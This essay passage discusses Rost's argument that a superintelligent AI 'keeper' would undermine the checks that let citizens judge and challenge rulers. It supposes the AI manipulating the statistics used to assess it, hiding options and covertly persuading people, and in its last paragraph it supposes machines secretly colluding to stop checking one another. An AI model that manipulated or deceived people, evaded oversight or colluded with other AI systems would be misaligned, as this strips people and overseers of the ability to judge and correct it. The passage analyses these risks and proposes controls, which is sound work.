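Citizens need to be able to judge a decision before they can challenge it sensibly. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Politicians can't follow everything a central bank does, for instance, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. A machine ruler far beyond human understanding would weaken them all at once, because each works well only if people can tell how well the ruler is doing. The machine might even shape the statistics people used to judge it.

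Rost separates reasons people cannot see from reasons they could not follow even if they saw them. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a program's score for how likely an offender was to commit another crime. The company behind the program kept its method secret, but the method was simple enough for people to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse workers who typically cannot challenge the software that sets their workloads and cuts their hours, but superior intelligence did not cause the trouble in either case.

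A superintelligent keeper might reach a decision in a way that nobody could follow and still give reasons that people could assess. Rost expects its reasons to be beyond people, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that they can't. But no mathematician had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and people could easily check it once an AI had. The reasons for building a flood barrier would be easier to assess than the reasons for adopting a new constitution.

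People can also refuse what they do not understand, as patients do when they turn down an operation. So people who don't understand a keeper may still be able to say no, but that power is much less useful to them. Suppose a keeper makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them bad, and people can't tell which. If they block 100 at random, they should expect to stop one bad decision and 99 good ones.

If people have no power to refuse their keeper, not understanding it makes their position worse. In Pettit's account, domination is greater when the stronger party can interfere with less difficulty or danger. Misleading people counts as interference. A human tyrant who lies risks being caught, but a keeper whose thinking nobody could follow might hide an option from people, or persuade a town's residents that they had always wanted to move inland, with almost no risk of discovery.

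Rost suggests confining such a machine to matters where people can judge the results themselves, and having several machines check one another. People could tell whether a flood barrier had held, for example, but would find it much harder to tell if the machines had secretly agreed to stop checking.
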